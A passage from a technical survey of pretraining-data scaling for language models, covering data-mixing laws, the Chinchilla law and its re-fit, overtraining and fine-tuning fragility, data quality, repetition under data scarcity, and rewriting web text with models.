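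Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a reason for the dependence on model size. They treat text as a collection of skills. Common skills, such as basic grammar, appear in every domain, while rare ones belong to a single domain. As in Mohri and colleagues' account of junk text, a model uses its limited capacity for the most common patterns first. Raising the share of code makes rare programming skills more frequent, so the model learns them in place of rare skills from other domains. The loss on one domain therefore depends on the shares of all the others. A larger model has more capacity, so the competition shifts to rarer skills.

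The amount of data matters too, because a model needs enough examples of each skill. Dai and Zheng conclude that domains whose skills are harder to learn should get larger shares. Their theory fitted measured losses more closely than earlier formulas, with fewer adjustable numbers. It also predicted good mixes for models larger than those used to fit it. Its main simplification is to assume that domains share no rare skills, but on artificial data its predictions stayed accurate even when 40% of rare skills were shared.

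### When a second domain helps the first

The case for mixing is less obvious when a developer cares about only one domain. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a linear regression in which the same rule generates the answers in both domains. The inputs vary along many independent directions, from common patterns to rare ones. In domain i, the variation along the k-th direction is k^(−αᵢ), so a smaller α makes rare patterns more prominent. The target domain has n examples and the other has n^γ.

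If the noise in both domains is set to 1, the error from estimating direction k is roughly

k^(−α₁) / (n × k^(−α₁) + n^γ × k^(−α₂))

The numerator is the direction's importance in the target domain, and the denominator is the information that both domains provide about it. When α₂ is smaller than α₁ and γ is below 1, the target data can provide most of the information about common patterns, and the other domain can provide most of the information about rare ones.

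For example, if α₁ = 3, α₂ = 1.5 and γ = 0.8, the other dataset grows about 250-fold when the target data grows 1,000-fold. In the simplest version of the model, the error then falls by a factor of about 180 with the target data alone, 250 with the other data alone, and 400 with both. Here, mixing makes the error fall faster as the data grows, beyond the benefit of having more examples.

That result holds only for some combinations of spectra and dataset sizes. With α₂ = 2.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the two domains are too similar for mixing to improve the rate. Wu and colleagues also trained small language models under conditions that matched their theory, and the loss on the target domain fell faster with a mix of the two domains than with either alone.

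## How much does a model of fixed size gain from more data?

To decide how much text to train on, developers usually use a scaling law from DeepMind that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. According to this law, a small model keeps improving with more text, but by less and less, and its loss never falls below a limit that depends on its size.

### The Chinchilla law

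Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The terms mean the following:

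- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly how a writer will continue.
- A / N^0.34 is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B / D^0.28 is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their predictions. Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

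For a model with 7 billion parameters, the size term is 0.18 however long the model trains. Only the data term shrinks:

| Training tokens | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 140 billion (20 per parameter) | 0.31 | 2.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 2.05 |
| 15 trillion | 0.08 | 1.96 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.87 |

Training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion lowers the loss by about 0.10, which means the model gives each correct token about 10% more probability on average. This takes 15 times as much compute. Unlimited further text could lower the loss by only another 0.08. The law assumes that all the text is new, and repeated text lowers the loss less.

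### Can it catch up with a model ten times larger?

The law predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla. A 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same loss after about 40 trillion tokens, or 5,700 per parameter, using 2.8 times as much compute as Chinchilla did. This estimate depends heavily on the law's constants.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original results, so they read 240 of them off a published plot, using each point's position and colour. Their own fit was:

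loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two mistakes. First, the paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849, the value in its source files, to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them, so it stopped before it found the best values. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this.

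Here are the predictions from the published constants, the same constants without rounding, and the re-fitted ones:

| | Published | Unrounded | Re-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, 140 billion tokens | 2.18 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| 7B model, 1 trillion tokens | 2.05 | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| 7B model, 15 trillion tokens | 1.96 | 1.95 | 2.03 |
| 7B model, unlimited tokens | 1.87 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 70B model, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
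| Tokens the 7B model needs to match the 70B | 40 trillion | 106 trillion | never |
| Compute compared with the 70B model | 2.8 times | 7.6 times | none is enough |

In all three versions, the small model's size term, which is the loss it incurs by being small, is about 0.10 higher than Chinchilla's. To make up for this, its data term has to be about 0.10 lower than Chinchilla's. That is possible with the published constants, which put Chinchilla's data term at 0.16. With the re-fitted constants, Chinchilla's data term is only 0.08, so the small model can't make up the difference even with unlimited data, because its own data term can't go below zero. The versions therefore differ in how much Chinchilla itself still had to gain from more text.

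The re-fitted constants are more believable. They imply that the best balance of size and data is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the estimates Hoffmann and colleagues got from two other methods. The original constants imply about 70. Under the original constants, a model with 20 billion parameters could match Chinchilla after 4.3 trillion tokens with 11% less compute, so Chinchilla would not have been compute-optimal. Under the re-fitted constants, the smaller model would need 16 trillion tokens and 3.3 times Chinchilla's compute.

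The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it stayed about the same under three ways of counting the original models' parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in one of the two other methods, but mainly covers cases where the exponents for size and data differ more than they do here.

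Even so, "never" is too strong a conclusion. The small model's floor is only 0.025 above Chinchilla's loss, and losses read from a colour scale are accurate to about 0.01 at best. The standard error of the re-fitted B is more than half its value. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), also reported errors in how the first version of the re-fit extracted the data. More importantly, none of the original runs went beyond 500 billion tokens, so any answer in the tens of trillions is a long extrapolation. The law gives good reason to expect that matching a model ten times larger would take several times the larger model's compute, but it can't show whether a match is possible.

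### Why developers overtrain small models

A developer who cared only about the cost of training would stop a 7-billion-parameter model at about 140 billion tokens and spend any further compute on a larger model. But people also have to run the model after training, and each token it reads or writes takes about 2N operations. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore looked for the size and training length that reach a given loss with the lowest total:

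total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens in use

Suppose a developer plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens after deployment. By one calculation, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data to reach the same loss would cut the total compute for training and use by 17%. If the plan were instead a 30-billion-parameter model expected to process 10 trillion tokens, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would save 28%. When expected use is low, the compute-optimal model, which minimizes training compute alone, is already close to the best choice.

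Sardana and colleagues used the published Chinchilla constants, which overstate how easily data can replace parameters, so the real savings are probably smaller. The re-fitted constants still favour overtraining if demand is high enough. The 20-billion-parameter model that matches Chinchilla would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ more operations to train, but would save 10¹¹ operations on every token processed in use. Its total computation, including training, would be lower than Chinchilla's after about 14 trillion tokens of use.

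As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, models far above 20 tokens per parameter are overtrained on purpose, to be cheap to run. The ratio for small models has risen a great deal:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
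| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 190 |

The more recent DeepSeek V4 has a ratio of about 600 tokens per parameter. Larger models tend to have lower ratios, partly because a 32-billion-parameter model would need almost 120 trillion tokens to reach 3,700 tokens per parameter.

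### Does the law hold in very long runs?

Nearly all of the original Chinchilla runs used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. To test longer training, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000, and the others stopped at 1,000 or fewer. As tokens per parameter increased, loss kept falling and average scores on a broad set of tests kept rising.

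They saw this as evidence against a "critical size", below which a model could never match a compute-optimal one. But a loss that is still falling doesn't rule out a floor. At 10,000 tokens per parameter, the smallest model had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The published Chinchilla constants put its loss 0.16 above its floor, and the re-fitted ones put it 0.07 above. Both sets of constants therefore predict that its loss would still be falling.

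When Sardana and colleagues fitted the law only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of more data in longer runs. Its constants also changed when they included every run. E, which is supposed to be a fixed property of the text, rose from 0.17 to 1.45. No version of the law fitted the smallest model's long runs well.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the fitted constants can change greatly with the choice of training runs. It compares fits to runs in which model size and data grew together with fits to runs that varied them more independently. On Wikipedia text, the constant A was 4.26 million in the first case and 239 in the second. When larger models always get more data, it is hard to separate the effect of size on the loss from the effect of data.

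The form of the law may also be part of the problem. It adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that going from 1 trillion to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.10 whether the model has 7 billion or 70 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the effect of each depends on the other. On one large set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to more data was less than half that of the Chinchilla form. The Chinchilla law predicts loss reasonably well near the conditions of the runs used to fit it, but poorly for a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

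### When longer training makes a model harder to adapt

A lower pre-training loss doesn't guarantee a better finished model, because developers still have to fine-tune it to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training, choosing the learning rate that worked best for the new task. Before fine-tuning, the copies that had trained for longer were always better. After fine-tuning on a set of instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC. Its results were about the same as those of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

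They call this catastrophic overtraining. It didn't appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The small model's problem began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show it.

The saved copies also came from a single run whose learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, models that had trained for longer lost more of their ability, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar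 effect. A lower rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

Their theory uses a simple linear network that learns patterns in order of strength. Suppose the network has d inputs and outputs, and the noise added to each parameter has variance γ². Learning a pattern of strength σ then changes the loss of the disturbed network by about

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

If 2dγ² is 2, learning a pattern of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15, and learning one of strength 3 lowers it by 3. Learning a pattern of strength 1 raises the loss by 1, because the noise in storing it adds more loss than the pattern removes. Longer training adds weaker and weaker patterns, so at some point it makes the disturbed network worse.

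Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the problem to the falling learning rate. They measured how much a little noise changed models' predictions at different points in pre-training. SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that time, then rose sharply when the rate came down at the end. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

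Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. Differences in the final learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, because all the small models in the controlled experiment finished at a learning rate of zero and those trained for longer were still more fragile. In both papers, a low learning rate during fine-tuning helps, at least when the model can still learn the new task that way.

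Changes to pre-training can help too. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers who found the problem, start from an approximation for small changes to a trained model:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × (distance the parameters move)² × curvature

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises around the model's current parameters. A training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss can reduce it. In models of 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, this method cut the rise in pre-training loss after fine-tuning on code from 0.5 to 0.1. It roughly doubles the computation per step, so OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, was trained with it for only a further 50 billion. This reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.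 Higher learning rates and a shorter final decay also helped in the small models, even when they made the pre-training loss slightly worse.

Overtraining therefore harms some small models, but the harm seems to depend on the training method as much as on the number of tokens. A developer can check for it by fine-tuning a few saved copies of the model before choosing which to release.

### Adding data quality to the law

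The Chinchilla law counts every token as equal. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean data and closer to 0 for worse data:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ)

Data quality Q appears only in the data term, so better data has the same effect as more data. That term equals B / (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so a corpus of D tokens with quality Q is equivalent to D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. Even perfect data doesn't change E or the size term, so it can't lower the minimum loss a small model can reach.

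Under the published Chinchilla constants, cleaning that doubled the effective amount of data would lower a 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.03 at 1 trillion tokens, but by only 0.015 at 15 trillion. If each filtered token were as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones, 15 trillion filtered tokens would equal about 40 trillion ordinary ones, and the model would match Chinchilla's loss. Under the re-fitted constants, the model could not match it however much the data improved. Direct comparisons of small and large models are a better test of how much good data helps.

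The law also implies that developers with better data should train larger models on fewer tokens per parameter, because the data term is already small. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues that found this.

Subramanyam and colleagues tested their law by adding artificial noise to text, rather than by comparing good and bad web pages. They trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4. In up to half of the documents, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones, and they defined Q as the share of documents left untouched. They used seven noise levels and ran each combination of noise level and data size three times, for a total of 63 runs. They did the same with a translation model, using a different kind of noise.

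For language modelling, the exponent on data quality (γ) was 0.401 and the exponent on data quantity (β) was 0.396. Effective data scales with quality to the power γ/β, which is 1.01, so it shrinks about as fast as quality does. If a quarter of the documents are corrupted, the corpus is worth about three-quarters of its size, as though the corrupted documents had taught the model nothing. The paper concludes that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality because γ is less than 1. This is true for translation, where γ/β is about 0.69, but not for language modelling.

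The experiments used only one model size for each task, so they couldn't test how quality interacts with size. The damage from noise shrank with more data about as the law predicts, which suggests that the noise wasn't raising the lowest loss that more data could reach in these runs. Random tokens are a crude stand-in for low-quality text, though, because an advert, for example, is fluent and full of product details that a model can try to learn.

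### Junk that takes up capacity

If a model uses some of its parameters on useless details, training on bad data might be more like shrinking the model than shrinking the corpus. Suppose, for example, that junk takes up half the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model. Replacing N with N/2 in the Chinchilla law raises the lowest loss the model could reach with more data by 0.05. Removing the junk would undo that increase, which adding more data of the same kind could never do.

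Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people with random details, such as birth dates, universities and employers, so that they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

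They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, in the form of biographies of 100 million other people. Each of these people appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The models still met every useful fact as often as before, so training took eight times as long. This is how much less the models stored about the useful people, compared with models that had 100 exposures and no junk:

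| Exposures to each useful fact | Reduction in stored facts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold |
| 600 | 1.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold |

The last row understates the damage, because models without junk store twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100. When both models have the same number of exposures, the junk therefore reduces storage about 2.6-fold at 1,000 exposures, compared with 20-fold at 100. The effect is much weaker with more training, so at least part of it is slower learning rather than a permanent loss of capacity. The experiments don't show whether it would disappear completely with even more training.

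How much harm junk does depends heavily on its type. When the junk biographies repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models learned them easily and stored as many useful facts as they did without junk. Mohri and colleagues' nonsense words also did almost no harm to larger models, perhaps because a model soon learns that it can't predict them. The most harmful junk may be text that looks like useful information but whose details never recur, such as serial numbers.

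Allen-Zhu and Li also found a remedy that doesn't require removing the junk. They put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia article. With 100 exposures, this reduced the loss of storage from 20-fold to 2-fold. With 300 exposures, the models stored as much as those trained with 100 exposures and no junk. The models learned to give priority to text that followed the token without being given its meaning.

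According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), a model with limited capacity can learn almost nothing from a fact-rich source that makes up less than a certain share of the mix, because the model uses its capacity for patterns that lower the overall loss more. Above that share, learning starts abruptly. The threshold is higher for smaller models, so a share of reference text that helps a large model may do nothing for a small one.

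## What happens when the good data runs out?

DCLM's corpus holds 3.8 trillion tokens, fewer than many models now train on. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) reports that Qwen3, Alibaba's model family, was trained on 36 trillion tokens in many languages. DCLM's corpus also has less distinct text than its size suggests. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33% of it at the 7B-2x scale, and 83% when starting from 20 times as much web crawl data.

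A developer who wants to keep training after the good text runs out can repeat that text, loosen the filter, or have a language model write more.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, many of them on repeated text. They assume that each pass through the same text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as:

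effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant R* came out at 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. For 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens trained on | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
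| 10 | 1 trillion | 781 billion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1.64 trillion |

The first few repeats of the same text are nearly as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained on 178 billion unique tokens.

The law discounts excess parameters as well as repeated tokens, so the 373 billion figure reflects the whole discount only for models of up to about 5 billion parameters. That is the compute-optimal size for 100 billion unique tokens, and parameters beyond it lose value in the same way as repeated tokens, but faster. A 20-billion-parameter model would count as having about 16.6 billion. When Muennighoff and colleagues left out the parameter discount, R* fell to 2.9, and four passes would then be worth only 287 billion tokens.

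The law also can't predict when repeating data will make a model worse. After enough passes over the same text, a model starts to memorize it and its loss on new text rises. Before fitting the law, Muennighoff and colleagues removed most runs where this happened, because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

### Why larger models tolerate fewer passes

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, allow for harm by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

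loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + P × R × N / U

D counts every training token, including repeats, so in the D term repeated text helps as much as new text would. The last term is a penalty for repetition, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. This version has only one new constant, P, but it fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own published runs better than their law did.

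They then trained the model that each law recommended for a given amount of text and compute. For their own law, they used a more flexible version. The table shows the recommended size and number of passes, followed by the perplexity.

| Unique tokens | Compute | Chinchilla | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.90 |
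| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.73 |

With 500 million tokens, the models chosen using the two older laws got worse when the compute was doubled. Under the new law, extra compute should go into a larger model trained for fewer passes, which doesn't help a developer who needs a small model.

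Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on repeated text and compared each with a model of the same size trained on equally many new tokens. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, was about

0.0203 × (R × N / U)^1.07

This is nearly the same combination of repeats, parameters and unique tokens as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, and it explains why studies have disagreed about the effect of model size. The best number of passes through the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion when every model had the same billion unique tokens. For web text, it stayed near 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model.

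Longer training also makes repetition more worthwhile. When Chai and Xiong trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about five passes over the data. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for effective data would put the halfway point at about 25 passes. The difference may be partly because Muennighoff and colleagues discount parameters separately, and partly because Chai and Xiong's training settings did nothing to discourage memorization.

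Small models should therefore lose little from repeated data. By Chai and Xiong's formula, a 7-billion-parameter model that went through DCLM's corpus ten times would lose less than 0.001 bits per byte to repetition. That is a long extrapolation, since the run would have over 5,000 tokens per parameter. The corpus also has many near-duplicates, so it contains less unique text than its size suggests, but the ratio of parameters to unique text would still be low.

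The number of passes over scarce text that works best in a small trial run may not work best for a larger model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on mixes that were 80% scarce text. When the scarce text was a collection of mathematical and scientific writing, 16 passes worked better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. For a model with 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, with half the training tokens.

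Text can be reused more times when only part of the training mix repeats. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that scarce text, such as German or mathematics, could be used 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mix was new web text. The new text seems to limit memorization.

The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that showing a model each chunk of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole corpus before starting again. Repetition also did more harm on code than on prose. After 16 passes, a small model's loss on code from GitHub was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while its loss on books hadn't risen.

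### Repeat the best text or use more of the rest?

Fang and colleagues compared these two choices directly. DCLM's pipeline keeps only about a tenth of the text that passes RefinedWeb's rules. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, either as one pass through RefinedWeb text or as several passes through a smaller amount of DCLM text. They also varied the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorization. These are the CORE scores for DCLM text:

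| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Ten passes reduced performance by 6.1 points at the usual weight decay but by only 2.7 when weight decay was doubled. With the doubled setting, ten passes through DCLM text produced a better model than one pass through RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues say that repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times would probably work better if text were much scarcer than compute, which is consistent with Mohri and colleagues' results with unfiltered text.

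The choice can differ from page to page. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues cut 280 billion tokens of DCLM text to 138 billion and trained 7-billion-parameter models on it. Keeping the duplicates as they occurred gave a CORE score of 34.1. Removing them and then including up to five copies of each page, with more copies of pages with higher quality scores, gave 41.2.

Repeating strictly filtered text also worked in German, which has far less web text than English. Aynetdinov and colleagues started from the 496 million German pages in FineWeb2 and trained three classifiers. One checks that a page is coherent, one that it is informative, and one that it explains things clearly enough to be educational. Only 5% of pages passed all three, and these made up a "dense core" of 28 billion tokens. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, repeating the smaller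 selections as often as necessary, and averaged six tests:

| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4% |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5% |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0% |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6% |
| Dense core | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2% |
| Messmer and colleagues' filter | 35 billion | 2.9 | 37.3% |
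| Filter from the company Aleph Alpha | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1% |

Starting with random pages and switching to the dense core halfway gave 37.6%, so variety early in training didn't help either. Aynetdinov and colleagues then doubled the run to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes through the dense core. The average rose by another 0.9 points in the 350-million-parameter model and by 2.1 points in a model with 1 billion parameters. The smaller model also still scored higher than one trained on 200 billion tokens of random pages without repeats.

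These experiments show that the benefit of a good filter can outweigh the harm from the repetition it causes. They don't measure that harm, because the stricter selections also needed more passes. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that it would be tiny here, since even the 1-billion-parameter model had 28 unique tokens per parameter. The comparison also slightly favors the dense core, because each selection had its own tokenizer and the dense core's used fewer tokens per word. As a result, 100 billion tokens held about 13% more words in the dense core than in the random sample. The poor result for Aleph Alpha's filter suggests that repetition can't make up for a weak selection.

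At some point, a filter becomes so strict that the gain in quality doesn't make up for having to repeat the little data it keeps. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* describes mixing the text a classifier scored highest in a DCLM corpus with the rest of the corpus. The top 1% was only 26 million tokens. In runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% gave the lowest loss on the kind of text the classifier was trained to find. The top 10% did better in longer runs, and by 30 billion tokens its best loss was 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%.

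Adding code is another way to get more training data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code without lowering its average score on 19 language tasks. They suggest doubling the size of a corpus by adding code and then training on it four times, which would give eight times as many training tokens.

### Using extra compute in place of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by only 3%. They therefore asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text if compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of DCLM text and chose the best model size and number of passes for the usual training settings. The lowest loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than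 one with 600 million.

Much stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, solved this problem. Larger models were now always better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as it would have with the usual settings and 2.1 times as much text. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that raising weight decay tenfold cut their penalty for repetition by about 70%.

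Kim and colleagues got a further gain from an ensemble, which averages the predictions of models trained separately on the same text. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the usual settings did with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute through distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without generated text. It therefore kept most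 of the ensemble's benefit while needing an eighth of the compute to run. None of these experiments pre-trained on more than 1.6 billion tokens of web text, so expecting the same gains with trillions of tokens is a projection.

### Rewriting web pages

Developers can also have a language model rewrite existing pages, a technique researchers call rephrasing. For example, the model might turn a rambling post about bicycle repair into a numbered tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Nvidia did this on a large scale for its Nemotron-CC dataset.

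Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of doing it. In each of their main experiments, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original. Both halves came from FineWeb pages with a high educational score, and Google's Gemma 3 1B did the rewriting. These are average scores over 12 tests, out of 100:

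| Training text | Average |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as mathematics problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| Rewritten as a table with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Rewritten as a list of frequent questions | 14.5 |
| Rewritten as a tutorial | 14.3 |
| DCLM, no rewriting | 13.8 |
| Shortened to the essentials | 13.2 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
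| The same FineWeb pages, no rewriting | 11.8 |

Scores varied by up to half a point between repeated runs, so the tutorials' lead over DCLM could be chance, but the mathematics problems' lead is probably real. Even a plain Wikipedia-style rewrite scored more than a point higher than the original FineWeb pages.

Increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion parameters didn't help. With mathematics problems, the average score was 13.8 when the generator had 270 million parameters, 15.3 with 1 billion and 14.8 with 27 billion. The choice of model family mattered more. Across the mathematics, table, FAQ and tutorial formats, SmolLM2 1.7B averaged 16.6, while five other families of similar size averaged between 14.5 and 15.5. SmolLM2's training had included rewriting tasks, and its output was more varied than that of Qwen3, which began 7,619 of 10,000 sampled mathematics problems with the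 same word. But Qwen3 followed the instructions better. In a smaller sample, all of its problems came with a solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's.

Original text was still necessary. Models trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, two points lower than models trained on the half-and-half mix, mostly because they did worse on common-sense tests.

Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion rewritten tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. An earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens, generated with a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 GPU-hours.

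### Where does the gain from rewriting come from?

Part of the lead comes from practice with the format of the tests. Training on SmolLM2's tables raised the score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM. Each table ended with a question about its contents, so the model had practiced almost the same task. Because SQuAD is one of 12 tests, that gain adds about 1.6 points to the average, probably around half of the total lead. On HellaSwag, the tables lowered the score from 9.3 to 7.7.

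The content of the original page matters too. When Niklaus and colleagues turned FineWeb pages with low educational scores into tutorials and mixed them with high-scoring originals, the average was 13.0, compared with 14.3 for tutorials made from high-scoring pages. High-scoring pages alone gave 11.8, so rewritten poor pages were still more useful than extra good ones, which is promising for a developer who is short of good text.

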